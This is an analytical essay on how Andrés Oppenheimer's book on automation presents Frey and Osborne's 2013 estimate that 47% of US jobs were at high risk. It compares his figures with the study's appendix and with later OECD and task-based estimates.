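# Andrés Oppenheimer's use of the Frey and Osborne automation-risk estimates

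## What did Frey and Osborne estimate in 2013?

The journalist Andrés Oppenheimer was writing a syndicated foreign-affairs column for the *Miami Herald* and hosting a show on CNN en Español when his book on the future of work, *The Robots Are Coming!*, came out in English in 2019. The book starts from an Oxford University study that put about 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation (Oppenheimer, 2019). He says the study made him focus on the subject, and he began his reporting by going to Oxford to interview Frey and Osborne.

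The economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Maike Osborne studied how susceptible existing jobs were to computerization, meaning the automation of a job with computer-controlled equipment. That equipment included mobile robots and machine learning, which is software that infers its rules from data. Osborne published the study as Michael A. Osborne. It first appeared as a working paper, *The Future of Employment* (2013). The abstract of the later journal version, *The future of employment* (2017), leaves out the sentence with the 47% figure.

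Economists had already divided work into routine tasks, which follow rules that a programmer can write down, and non-routine tasks, which do not. They expected computers to take over only the routine ones. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task. In 2010 Google announced that it had made several Toyota Priuses drive themselves. Frey told the Super Data Science Podcast, in *AI, Automation and the Future of Work* (2025), that the 2013 paper was an attempt to update the old framework. In the new version, machines could do almost any task with enough data available, unless the task ran into an engineering bottleneck.

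### The engineering bottlenecks

Frey and Osborne drew their list of bottlenecks from the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. One bottleneck was perception and manipulation. Robots in 2013 struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered room, grip irregular ones, and recover after dropping something. Private homes were therefore much harder for them to work in than warehouses.

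Frey and Osborne argued that creative intelligence was a bottleneck because nobody could define what makes a joke or design good precisely enough to put it in a program. Computers could already produce new ones easily. For social intelligence, they pointed to the difficulty of reading human emotion in real time and responding sensibly. Even in plain text, chatbots had so far failed to convince the judges of the Loebner Prize, an annual contest in which programs try to pass for human.

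Frey and Osborne thought that occupations demanding a lot of these abilities were unlikely to be automated within a decade or two, but they did not call the bottlenecks permanent. They noted that employers can sometimes get around one by rearranging the work. Amazon's warehouse robots, for example, navigated using bar-code stickers on the floor. Prefabrication moves building work from an irregular site into a factory, where it is easier to automate.

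### From 70 labels to 702 probabilities

Frey and Osborne used O\*NET, a database developed for the US Department of Labor that describes occupations in detail, based largely on surveys of the people who work in them. They matched its 2010 edition to official employment figures and dropped the occupations that lacked data, leaving 702 occupations that covered 138.4 million jobs, about 97% of US employment.

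To create training examples, Frey and Osborne then worked with a group of machine-learning researchers to read the O\*NET descriptions of 70 occupations and label each one 1 (automatable) or 0 (not automatable). An occupation got a 1 only if the group thought that state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming that the necessary data existed. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about. The appendix lists 37 ones and 33 zeros. Cashiers, taxi drivers, accountants and paralegals got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers, plumbers and waiters got a 0.

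To extend these judgements to the other 632 occupations, Frey and Osborne described every occupation by nine O\*NET variables that stand for the bottlenecks.

| Engineering bottleneck | O\*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity; manual dexterity; work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality; knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness; negotiation; persuasion; assisting and caring for others |

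Most of these are ratings of how much of an ability the work requires. On the manual dexterity scale, for example, screwing in a light bulb requires a low level, packing oranges into crates quickly requires a medium level, and open-heart surgery requires a high level.

A classifier then turned the nine numbers into a probability. (A classifier is a program that sorts new cases into categories on the pattern of cases that people have already labelled.) For each occupation it estimates a single score, f, which can be any positive or negative number, and converts the score with the logistic formula:

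P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

A score f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. The 70 labels determine how f depends on the nine variables. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a method that assumes occupations with similar ratings have similar scores. An occupation gets a high f if it resembles those labelled 1, a low f if it resembles those labelled 0, and a probability near 0.5 if it resembles none of the 70. The method also lets variables interact, so dexterity, for example, might matter only in jobs that require little persuasion.

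To check the classifier, Frey and Osborne trained it on a random half of the labelled occupations, had it predict the labels of the other half, and repeated this a hundred times. It scored 0.894 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, which means it would rank an occupation labelled 1 above an occupation labelled 0 about nine times in ten. A simpler linear model scored 0.827.

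This is a good result, but it measures agreement with the researchers' own opinions. The group labelled taxi drivers, bus drivers and delivery drivers automatable. A classifier that learns from the label for taxi drivers and then predicts the same label for delivery drivers is scored as correct, whether or not vehicles ever drive themselves. Frey and Osborne distinguished these labels from whether an occupation is truly computerizable, which they gave a separate symbol, and noted that one can judge this only after it has happened.

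They also let the classifier's estimates override the labels, because they thought some labels were probably mistaken. The group had marked waiters 0, but the classifier put them at 0.94. In *Automation and the future of work*, Osborne and Frey (2018) counted this as a success because Eatsa, a restaurant chain without waiters, had since opened, though one chain is weak evidence about a whole occupation. The classifier also moved hunters and trappers from 0 to 0.77, which is harder to see as a correction.

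### From probabilities to 47%

Frey and Osborne sorted the 702 occupations into low risk (a probability below 0.3), medium risk (0.3 to 0.7) and high risk (above 0.7), without arguing for either cut-off. Low-risk occupations accounted for 33% of US employment, medium-risk ones for 19% and high-risk ones for 47% (the shares don't add up to 100% because of rounding). The data covered 138.4 million jobs, so 47% is about 65 million.

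An invented town with 1,000 workers and four occupations shows how such a figure arises.

| Occupation | Workers | Probability | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 300 | 0.95 | High |
| Warehouse clerks | 170 | 0.75 | High |
| Mechanics | 200 | 0.60 | Medium |
| Nurses | 330 | 0.05 | Low |

The cashiers and clerks make up 470 of the 1,000 workers, so 47% of the town's employment is at high risk. No occupation in the town has a 47% probability of automation. The average probability, weighted by the number of workers, is 0.30 × 0.95 + 0.17 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.33 × 0.05, or about 55%.

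The high-risk share is also more sensitive than the average to small changes near the 0.70 cutoff. If the clerks' probability were revised from 0.75 to 0.69, the average would barely move, from 55% to 54%, but the high-risk share would drop from 47% to 30%, because all 170 clerks would leave the group at once. Some real occupations are about as close to the cutoff. Frey and Osborne's 47% includes all carpenters, at 0.72, but no delivery drivers or maids, at 0.69. Frey and Osborne point out that the classifier confidently places most occupations at one end or the other, which makes their total less sensitive to small changes than the town's.

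Each probability belongs to an occupation and is the classifier's estimate of how likely it is that machines could do all of the work. Even the 55% would therefore not be the average worker's chance of losing a job, which also depends on whether employers buy the machines and whom they then dismiss. A BBC web tool gave the public some encouragement to read the scores as personal risks. According to a case study submitted to the REF, the UK's national assessment of university research, Frey and Osborne worked with the BBC in 2015 on the tool, called "Will a robot take your job?", in which users looked up their own occupation.

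Telemarketers are at the top of the ranking, at 0.99. Cashiers score 0.97, retail salespeople 0.92 and heavy-truck drivers 0.79. Computer programmers fall in the middle at 0.48. Reporters, Oppenheimer's own trade, get 0.11, and elementary school teachers less than 0.01. Most workers in transport and logistics are at high risk, as are most office support staff and factory workers. Frey and Osborne were more surprised to find many service jobs also at high risk, since services had supplied most of the recent growth in US employment. Risk fell steeply as wages and education rose, which implied a change from earlier decades, when computers had mainly displaced people in the middle of the pay scale.

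### What the estimate leaves out

Frey and Osborne estimate what technology could do. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they write, and they explain why actual automation might differ from their estimate. Where labour is cheap, a machine may not be worth buying. Regulators or public resistance can hold a technology back. Technological forecasts also have a poor record, and they cite the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who in 1970 expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within eight years.

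Automation destroys some jobs, but it also draws companies into industries where productivity has risen, and those companies hire. Frey and Osborne examined only the job losses, and only for the mix of jobs that existed in 2010, although they acknowledged that the hiring had historically been the stronger effect. Their 47% figure therefore leaves out new jobs and is compatible with rising employment. It is not a forecast of technological unemployment, which occurs when machines replace workers faster than new jobs appear.

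The study's estimates are also occupation-based, so everyone in an occupation gets the same risk. A bookkeeper who spends the day entering invoices and one who spends it sorting out disputes with suppliers both get 0.98. Frey and Osborne listed this as a limitation, and later researchers based their main objection on it.

Frey and Osborne are less consistent about timing. They write that high-risk occupations are "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years ...", which would mean between 2023 and 2033 if counted from 2013. They add that one can treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the highest-scoring occupations going first, and they say in their introduction that they will argue that legal writing and truck driving "will soon be automated". Yet in the section on limitations they decline to predict how many years it will take to overcome any bottleneck. Their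 method cannot support a timeline, because the 70 labels have no dates. A score of 0.95 rather than 0.75 means a higher estimated probability that a job is automatable, not that it will be automated sooner.

Frey and Osborne have since emphasized the paper's cautious passages. In 2018 they wrote that their study "wasn't even a prediction" and did not address the pace of automation. They compared it to an assessment someone might have made in 1900, when more than 40% of employed Americans worked in agriculture. The share is now below 2%. The comparison makes 47% seem less outlandish, but the decline of farm work took far longer than a decade or two. Their claim that they gave no timeline is also hard to reconcile with the sentences in the paper that give a loose one.

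Seven years after the study, Frey told the New Statesman that a job at risk of automation will not necessarily be automated, since the outcome also depends on what businesses want and on politics. In the same interview, he called the study "the most methodologically solid prediction out there".

*Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne's reappraisal after the arrival of generative AI, describes the 2013 result as 47% of jobs being "exposed" to advances in machine learning and robotics. The word is milder than the earlier "at risk", and it can be confused with the term in newer research, where exposure means that AI could perform or change some of a job's tasks, whether or not the job is lost. The 2013 labels were stricter, since an occupation got a 1 only if machines could do all of it.

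## How does Oppenheimer present the study, and how closely does he follow it?

Oppenheimer gives the 47% figure three times in the opening pages of his book, and the claim changes each time. In the first sentence of the prologue, he cites an Oxford study's prediction that "47 percent of U.S. jobs are at risk of being replaced" over the next fifteen to twenty years. A few pages later, he introduces Frey and Osborne as the researchers who predicted that "47 percent of current jobs will disappear in the near future". In Chapter 1 of the Spanish original, *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, he writes that 47% of jobs could disappear in the next 15 or 20 years because of automation (Oppenheimer, 2018).

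The first version is close to the study. It names the country, and "at risk" is Frey and Osborne's own term for jobs in the high-risk group. They protested in 2018 that they had not made a prediction, but they had written "our predictions" in the paper itself, and their own research centre, the Oxford Martin School, still called the result "a startling prediction" in *Robot-proof* (2019). It would be unfair to blame Oppenheimer for using the same word.

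"Will disappear" is a much stronger claim. For 47% of jobs to disappear, every high-risk occupation would have to be automatable, and employers would then have to replace everyone in it. The study's own probabilities make even the first condition unlikely. Carpenters, for example, count towards the 47% with a score of 0.72, which leaves a 28% chance that machines can't do all of their work. Oppenheimer's word "current" is accurate, though, since Frey and Osborne looked only at jobs that existed in 2010.

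In chapter 1, Oppenheimer restores the uncertainty by writing "could", but the sentence no longer mentions the United States. This matters because the 47% is a share of American workers. The same 702 probabilities would produce a different total in a country with, say, more farm labourers (0.87) or street vendors (0.94) and fewer managers. Lower wages would also give employers less reason to buy the machines. Oppenheimer does ask in the prologue whether automation will hit harder in rich countries or in the emerging economies of Asia, Eastern Europe and Latin America, but a reader who starts at chapter 1 could take 47% as a figure for the whole world.

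The deadline is also ambiguous. Frey and Osborne published in 2013, so "the next 15 or 20 years" should end between 2028 and 2033, but someone who bought the Spanish edition in 2018 could easily count from that year and arrive at 2033 to 2038. Oppenheimer is slightly more cautious than Frey and Osborne, because he leaves out the early part of their loose range of a decade or two.

### The Oxford interviews

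Frey told Oppenheimer that he had wanted to find out whether Silicon Valley's optimism about technology was justified. He suspected that robots and AI might be starting to replace more and more jobs, and that this could cause a serious social problem. So he asked Osborne, who taught a few blocks away in the engineering department, to help him build an algorithm to rank occupations by risk.

Oppenheimer wrongly writes that the two researchers fed this algorithm examples of jobs that automation was already displacing. The training labels were opinions, so his description makes the study sound more empirical than it was. Frey and Osborne explained that industry had not yet widely adopted most of the technology they were considering, so no historical data on its effects existed.

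Two pages later Oppenheimer quotes a better description from Osborne, who says he and Frey gave the algorithm 35 examples of jobs that were not very susceptible to automation and 35 of jobs that were. The study's appendix lists 33 and 37, a trivial difference.

The score for waiters surprised Oppenheimer, as it had the researchers. They had put waitresses among the safest workers because they thought personal contact was essential to the job, Osborne said, but the algorithm "told us that we were wrong" and that the work was routine and very easy to automate. When Oppenheimer asked how this could be, they replied that it was already happening. Oppenheimer mentions McDonald's, Chili's, Applebee's and Panera, where customers could order and pay on a tablet.

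Osborne's story gives the algorithm too much authority. Its score of 0.94 means only that waiters' ratings resemble those of workers whom the same group had called automatable. The group may have misjudged waiters, as Osborne concluded, or the ratings may leave out something about waiting tables that the group had noticed. Tablets don't show which explanation is right, because they take over ordering and payment but somebody still carries the plates.

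Oppenheimer found the ranking "somewhat merciless" and asked Frey and Osborne whether it was exaggerated. He pointed out that waiters have to improvise, and asked how a machine would deal with a diner who wants to swap one dish for another, or how a self-driving truck would deal with a dog that runs into the road. These are good questions, and they are close to the study's engineering bottlenecks of social intelligence and perception.

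According to Oppenheimer, both researchers gave him a resigned smile and talked about farming. Agriculture employed 60% of Americans in 1850, less than 5% in 1970 and about 2% at the start of this century. The country had 12 million farmers in 1910 and only 700,000 in 2010, although its population had tripled, yet living standards rose. By this reasoning, robots and AI could bring about a similar change.

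The example shows that a very common kind of work can almost disappear without leaving most people unemployed. But it leaves Oppenheimer's questions about the diner and the dog unanswered, and it is a poor guide to how quickly an occupation might shrink. A fall from 12 million to 700,000 over a century is an average decline of about 2.8% a year. At that rate, an occupation would lose about 43% of its workers in 20 years, which is a severe contraction but far from disappearance.

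Oppenheimer nevertheless called it a good point and added his own argument that scepticism is a bad guide to the future. He writes that if someone had told him ten years earlier that a voice called Siri would answer his questions, or that an app called Waze would direct him around traffic, he would have thought them mad. He also mentions online plane tickets and supermarket self-checkouts.

This argument is flawed because he picks only technologies that succeeded. A list of failed predictions, such as Marvin Minsky's, which Frey and Osborne cite, would make scepticism look wise. Siri and Waze are also evidence of what software can do, which is easier to show than the disappearance of an occupation.

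His own reporting partly supports the sceptics. Later in the chapter he describes staying at a hotel near Tokyo with two robot dinosaurs at the reception desk. One checked him in, but when he asked its name it growled, and after another question a human employee came out of a back room to help. She explained that for the moment the dinosaurs could handle only check-in and check-out.

### The ranking and the appendix

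Oppenheimer devotes about three pages to the occupations at the top of the ranking. Many of his figures match those in the paper's appendix, including the ones for telemarketers (99%), sports referees (98%), cashiers (97%) and restaurant cooks (96%), but others differ. The table gives both sets of figures as percentages.

| Occupation in the book | Oppenheimer | Frey and Osborne | Related occupation with a closer score |
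|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel concierges | 96% | 21% | Hotel desk clerks, 94% |
| Librarians | 99% | 65% | Library technicians, 99% |
| Truck drivers | 96% | 79% (heavy trucks) | None |
| Real estate agents | 97% | 86% | Real estate brokers, 97% |
| Taxi drivers | 96% | 89% | None |
| Insurance salespeople | 99% | 92% | Insurance underwriters, 99% |
| Tour guides | 96% | 91% | None |
| Waiters | Up to 97% | 94% | Restaurant hosts, 97% |

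All eight of Oppenheimer's figures are too high. Some errors look like mix-ups between neighbouring occupations. He probably meant hotel desk clerks by *conserje*, since he uses the same Spanish word for the dinosaurs that checked him in. Confusion with library technicians would likewise explain his 99% for librarians. Mix-ups of this kind don't explain his figures for taxi drivers, truck drivers and tour guides. He seems to have used 96% as a catch-all, because he gives that figure for paralegals and couriers (0.94 in the appendix), butchers (0.93) and pharmacy technicians (0.92).

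Correcting the table would move only concierges and librarians out of the high-risk group, so the errors hardly change the overall pattern of risk. They matter more to a reader who looks up one job. The table's 96% for truck drivers implies a 4% chance that machines can't do all of the work, while the study's 79% implies a 21% chance, about five times as high.

Oppenheimer also presents these percentages as chances that a job will disappear within 15 or 20 years, although the classifier's scores aren't tied to any deadline. He attributes reasons to the algorithm too, writing, for instance, that it "concluded" that software would replace librarians and customs agents because software processes information much better than people do. The algorithm produced only a number for each occupation, and Oppenheimer added the reasons himself. He also added the prediction that drones will take over decisions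 from referees.

His account of the professions departs further from the study. He writes that the ranking led many lawyers, accountants, doctors, bankers, executives and journalists to discover that their jobs might disappear, wholly or partly. Accountants do score 0.94, and bankers' scores vary by job, with loan officers at 0.98 and financial managers at 0.07. But lawyers score 0.035, chief executives 0.015, and physicians and surgeons 0.004, so people in those occupations would have found the ranking reassuring.

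Oppenheimer calls journalism one of the most threatened professions, although reporters score only 0.11 in the study. He had reasons for concern outside the study. *The Washington Post* was already publishing election stories written by software. According to a synopsis of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!* from the Subsecretaría de Educación Básica, part of the State of Mexico's education ministry, his second chapter also reports that the number of US journalists had fallen by 38% in a decade, from 66,000 to 41,000.

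The synopsis links that fall to free news on the internet. Frey and Osborne's score estimates whether machines could do a reporter's work, not whether readers will keep paying for it. Technology can shrink an occupation without automating it. Oppenheimer also describes travel agents as losing out to websites, yet they score just 0.10 in the appendix. His alarm about these two occupations may be better founded than the ranking, but the ranking is not evidence for it.

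### The book's reservations

Oppenheimer's most common hedge is that automation may affect only part of a job. He writes in the prologue that virtually no profession is safe, then adds that all of them are feeling the impact "at least somewhat". In chapter 1 he says every job has at least some activities that machines will take over. This claim is milder than the one behind the 47% and easier to defend. It is also closer to the approach of later researchers, who looked at the tasks of individual workers.

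Oppenheimer doesn't always distinguish the two claims. Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford, told him half-jokingly that a job can be automated if it is easy to explain, and otherwise it can't. This resembles the question Frey and Osborne asked when they labelled occupations, which was whether someone could specify the tasks well enough for a machine to perform them. Oppenheimer then restates the rule to say that if *most* of a person's tasks are fairly predictable, an algorithm or robot will sooner or later replace the job. Frey and Osborne required *all* of the tasks to be automatable before they labelled an occupation 1, meaning automatable.

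Oppenheimer is more careful about new jobs than the study's headline figure would require. In the first paragraph of the prologue, he says that people have always managed to create more jobs than technology destroyed, and asks whether they can continue to do so. He later calls it fortunate that history is full of technologies that wiped out whole industries while creating others that employed more people, but writes that it is not at all certain this will happen again. In his interview with Oppenheimer, Osborne also assumed that new jobs would appear in the coming years, and said that highly skilled or educated people would be well placed to move into them.

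The prologue also compares Kodak, which once had 140,000 employees, with Instagram, which had 13. Later in the book, Oppenheimer gives the optimists' reply to such comparisons. They argue that comparing AT&T's 758,000 employees some decades ago with Google's 55,000 leaves out all the jobs Google creates indirectly in other companies. The Subsecretaría de Educación Básica also summarizes Oppenheimer's exchange with Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur who expects machines to eliminate far more jobs. Oppenheimer asked Ford why replacing routine work should be a bad thing, and reminded him that poverty had fallen while technology accelerated.

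Despite these reservations, Oppenheimer still warns about technological unemployment, writing that he has little doubt about its importance in the coming decades. The Spanish edition calls it *the* most important issue, which the English softens to "one of the world's most pressing issues". The Spanish also describes jobs as disappearing at an exponential rate, while the English says only "growing numbers".

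The English translation is more insistent in one place, where Oppenheimer adds a sentence telling readers not to be fooled by low US unemployment in 2018, because the problem may show up as a gradual fall in wages instead. Displaced workers can end up in worse jobs rather than unemployed, but the addition makes his warning harder to test, since low unemployment no longer counts against it.

### Reception

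On the publisher's page for Oppenheimer's English edition, Frey calls the book a "timely and vivid account" and says everyone should read it. He and Osborne had complained in 2018 that people often took their estimates to imply "an employment apocalypse", so Frey evidently did not think the book as a whole made that mistake. But publishers collect endorsements to sell books, and this one is weak evidence that he had checked the percentages or approved of the phrase "will disappear".

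Reviewers criticized Oppenheimer's optimism more than his alarm. *Publishers Weekly* called his book "breezy, superficial" and found some factual sloppiness. Its main objection was that he played down the upheaval that would follow when whole professions, such as truck driving, disappeared, which the reviewer assumed would happen. In a longer review, the *New York Journal of Books* praised his interviews and his diagnosis of the problem, but noted that he had interviewed few workers and found little evidence for his closing argument that automation will eventually make the world a better place. Neither review mentions the 47% figure.

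The companies selling the book described that figure differently. Penguin Random House, in its US description of *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, said 47% of existing jobs were "at risk" over the next twenty years and presented Oppenheimer as a "cautious optimist" who did not expect massive unemployment. Audible begins its listing for the Spanish audiobook (2018) by stating flatly that robots or intelligent computers will replace 47% of jobs, then says they will probably replace almost half of all jobs within two decades.

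The Mexican ministry's synopsis begins in nearly the same words as the audiobook listing, which suggests that its writer borrowed from the publisher's advertising. It describes a reality that "seems unstoppable", in which computers will probably replace half of all jobs in the next two decades. It omits the listing's "almost" and its reference to the United States. The next sentence says that the Oxford study put 47% of jobs "at risk", again without naming the country. The synopsis then highlights Oppenheimer's chapter on teachers. In the appendix to the Frey and Osborne paper, elementary and secondary school teachers both have automation-risk scores below 0.01, among the lowest of all 702 occupations.

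## Why did later studies put far fewer jobs at high risk?

Frey and Osborne gave everyone in an occupation the same risk score. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (2016), Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn argued that this exaggerates how many jobs machines could take over completely. Employers usually automate particular tasks, and people with the same job title often do different ones. An occupation can therefore look fully automatable even though most of its workers spend part of the day on tasks a machine can't do.

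Bookkeeping clerks are one of their examples. Frey and Osborne put the occupation's automation risk at 98%, but in a US survey of what people do at work, only 24% of these clerks did their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. For retail salespeople, the risk score was 92%, but only 4% worked with neither.

For a group of 100 bookkeeping clerks, an occupation-based estimate puts all 100 at high risk because they share a score above 70%. If working with other people protects a job from automation, a task-based estimate might count only the 24 clerks who don't work with others.

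The example is less decisive than it looks. The 98% is a probability and the 24% is a share of workers, so the second figure doesn't correct the first. Contact with people doesn't always prevent automation, since a shop assistant who talks to customers all day can still lose the job to a website. The survey shows that clerks' work varies, but it doesn't show that 76% of them are safe from automation.

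### The two OECD studies

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, commissioned the 2016 study. For their main estimate, Arntz and colleagues used the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which asks people how often they do things like selling, advising others or solving complex problems at work. They converted the answers into rough shares of working time.

Arntz and colleagues then had to match these workers to Frey and Osborne's scores. The survey identified occupations only by broad group, so each American respondent matched several scores. The researchers began by giving those scores equal weight. They predicted each person's score from tasks and other characteristics, shifted weight towards the scores closest to the prediction, and repeated this until the weights settled. They used the final model to estimate each worker's risk in the United States and 20 other countries.

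"The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries" put 9% of US jobs at high risk, the same as the average across the 21 countries it studied. National figures ranged from 6% in Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. Other researchers had applied Frey and Osborne's occupation scores directly to Germany and got 59%.

Among US workers whose education ended with lower secondary school, 44% were at high risk, compared with 19% of those who had finished upper secondary school and at most 1% of university graduates.

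Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, extended the task-based approach to 32 countries. They used a finer classification of occupations and chose survey questions that matched the engineering bottlenecks. Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023) report in *The future of employment revisited* that Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated the link between bottlenecks and risk from Canadian data, which recorded occupations in more detail, and then applied it elsewhere.

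Nedelkoska and Quintini estimated that 14% of jobs were at high risk overall, and about 10% in the United States. Another 32% had a risk between 50% and 70%, which they took to mean that the work could change substantially. The OECD (2018) summarized the result in a policy brief, saying that one in seven jobs may be lost and many others will change significantly.

The two groups add up to 46%, which is close to 47% only by coincidence. The 46% covers 32 countries and includes every job with a risk above 50%. It is also debatable whether the middle group measures change at all, because a 60% probability that machines could do a job is not an estimate of how much of the job will change.

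### Frey and Osborne's reply

Osborne and Frey responded to both studies in April 2018. They thought variation within occupations probably played a minor role, since a taxi driver or cashier does essentially the same job everywhere, and they doubted it could explain the gap between 14% and 47%. They also complained that the OECD had published no breakdown by occupation to prove that it did. Frey repeated the complaint two years later, telling the New Statesman that the OECD paper lacked "a single plot or figure" on its key argument.

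Frey and Osborne's 47% estimate is for the United States, so it shouldn't be compared with the 14% figure, which covers 32 countries. The comparable US figure is about 10%, which makes the gap even wider.

They had a more specific objection to Arntz and colleagues, whose model included workers' sex, age, education and income. They wrote that the model implies a woman with a PhD who drives a taxi is less likely to lose her job to a self-driving car than a man who has driven a taxi for decades. The criticism is fair, since the car would replace both. They suggested that including these variables might also explain why Arntz and colleagues found fewer jobs at high risk than Nedelkoska and Quintini, who left them out. But for the United States alone, the estimate rose only from 9% to about 10%, which suggests the variables explain little of the gap.

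Osborne and Frey also defended their model as more accurate. When they hid some of the 2013 labels, their non-linear model predicted the hidden labels better than the OECD's linear model did. But a linear model does not necessarily give a low figure. In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) fitted one to the same 70 labels and nine O\*NET variables and got 54% of US workers at high risk, compared with 48% using Frey and Osborne's own scores and the same employment data.

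Their argument about how employers adapt is more persuasive. Even if tasks vary, they wrote, companies can simplify the work to take advantage of a new machine. Farm labourers in 1900 did somewhat different work depending on soil and weather, yet nearly all farms in the developed world eventually adopted the tractor. A survey of today's tasks can't measure future reorganization of this kind, so a task-based estimate may be too low in the long run. But reorganizing work takes time, so the argument is weaker over a decade or two.

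### Tasks, data or model?

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017) reported in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* that accounting for variation in tasks within occupations, with everything else held equal, lowered the share of US jobs at high risk from 38% to 9%. By this estimate, that variation explains 29 percentage points of the drop from 47% to 9%, and other differences between the studies explain the remaining nine.

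Coelli and Borland criticized Frey and Osborne, but they didn't accept this explanation either. They blamed the survey data, which sorted workers into only 39 broad occupation groups. Suppose half the workers in a group belong to an occupation with a score of 0.95 and half to one with 0.05. If the survey questions can't tell them apart, the model will give everyone about 0.5. Nobody in the group will then count as high risk, even if all workers within each occupation do identical work.

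Broad groups can't be the whole explanation, because Nedelkoska and Quintini used finer ones and still got about 10% for the United States. The low figures aren't limited to PIAAC either. In *Determinants of Automation Risk in the EU Labour Market*, Pouliakas (2018) used a different survey with very detailed job descriptions and put 14% of EU workers at high risk.

Lorenz and colleagues ran the most useful test, because they changed the model and the treatment of tasks separately. They first collected new labels by surveying 35 experts in Austria, 21 from machine learning and 14 from companies, in the winter of 2017–18. The experts judged whether algorithms or mobile robots would take over a significant part of the characteristic tasks of each of the country's most common occupations within ten years.

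Lorenz and colleagues used the experts' answers to train two kinds of model. They trained the first, a yes/no model like Frey and Osborne's, only on the 45 occupations on which at least three-quarters of the experts agreed, and coded each occupation as 1 or 0. They trained the second, a fractional model like the one Arntz and colleagues used in 2016, on the share of experts who said yes, so an occupation counted as 0.6 if 60% of them did. They then estimated the share of Austrian workers at high risk.

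| Model | Tasks | Workers at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Each worker's own | 45% |
| Fractional | Same for everyone in an occupation | 20% |
| Fractional | Each worker's own | 12% |

Changing the model made a difference of 33 percentage points, while allowing for variation within occupations made a difference of eight. The preprint, *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021), attributed the disagreement between studies mainly to the choice of model. The journal version attributes it to both factors.

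The choice of model greatly affects the headline figure because that figure counts only jobs with a risk above 70%. If half of all workers have a risk of 90% and the other half 10%, the average risk is 50% and half of all workers are at high risk. If everyone has a risk of 50%, the average is the same but nobody is at high risk. A yes/no model tends to produce the first pattern and a fractional model the second.

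The OECD studies also put many jobs at medium risk. The average US risk in the 2016 study was 38%, and the median job in the 2018 study had a risk of 48%. The 9% at high risk therefore does not mean that the other 91% of jobs are safe. Jobs do vary within occupations, but the Austrian test suggests that this variation explains less of the gap than Arntz and colleagues thought.

Lorenz and colleagues consider the lower shares more plausible, partly because the fractional model did better on data not used to train it. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.68 with the experts' answers, compared with slightly above 0.6 for the yes/no model. This support is modest because the fractional model predicted shares of experts, while the yes/no model predicted definite labels.

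### Problems with the expert labels

Both OECD studies depend on the judgements that Frey and Osborne collected in 2013. Arntz and colleagues used the scores derived from the 70 labels, and Nedelkoska and Quintini built on the labels themselves. If the original group overestimated what machines could do, that error also affects the lower estimates. Arntz and colleagues thought the group probably had, because experts tend to overestimate new technology.

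Coelli and Borland doubted that Frey and Osborne's group of experts knew enough about the occupations. The group labelled accountants and auditors fully automatable, although their O\*NET task list includes interviewing workers, conferring with company officials and recommending changes to how a business operates. The group also had to assume that all the necessary data existed, but collecting information is an important part of many jobs. Twelve of the 13 professional, managerial and technical occupations that it labelled automatable had average or above-average ratings for getting information. Frey and Osborne didn't explain how they combined the experts' opinions, which makes the exercise hard to repeat.

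The labels also fit poorly with the theory of engineering bottlenecks. Under that theory, jobs that require dexterity or work in cramped spaces should be harder to automate, but Coelli and Borland found no clear relationship between these requirements and the 70 labels. Across all the occupations, jobs that required more dexterity or more work in cramped spaces had higher automation scores.

Coelli and Borland also tested the arbitrary 70% cut-off and the share of US workers at high risk was quite sensitive to it. Moving the cut-off to 50% raised the share from 48% to 64%, and moving it to 90% lowered the share to 31%.

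The Austrian survey partly retests the original judgements. Its occupational categories don't exactly match the original ones (its figure for cooks, for instance, covers all cooks), and its figures are shares of experts rather than probabilities.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's score | Austrian experts who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 98% | 93% |
| Cashiers | 97% | 90% |
| Restaurant cooks | 96% | 3% |
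| Waiters | 94% | 18% |
| Accountants | 94% | 63% |
| Retail salespeople | 92% | 42% |
| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% | 79% |
| Reporters | 11% | 27% |
| Lawyers | 4% | 30% |

The two groups agree about clerks, cashiers and truck drivers but differ sharply about restaurant work. The Austrian question was easier to satisfy because it asked about a significant part of the tasks rather than all of them, yet hardly any of the experts thought cooks qualified. Their view of waiters also supports the Oxford group's original label rather than the classifier's score.

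Both panels gave their answers before ChatGPT existed, so none of these estimates accounts for what AI can do now. Neither does a 2020 estimate by the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, which put about 22% of Canadian employment at high risk and described that as lower than most earlier estimates. Some researchers now use language models instead of panels of people to rate occupations, but this creates a similar problem. According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, the economist Michelle Yin and her coauthors found that one model can rate an occupation as highly vulnerable while another rates it as much less so.

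### What the lower estimates mean for Oppenheimer

The 9% estimate came out two years before *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, and the 14% estimate some months before it. The published extract from the book mentions neither. The 14% estimate may have come too late for Oppenheimer's manuscript, but the 9% estimate was already part of the debate about the 47% figure.

The lower figures are most damaging to his statement that 47% of current jobs "will disappear". The two OECD studies put only about a tenth of US jobs at high risk. His percentages for individual occupations also look weaker, since a shop assistant's actual work may be quite different from the work the score is based on. The 14% average covers a range from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia, so the 47% is misleading where he gives it without naming the country.

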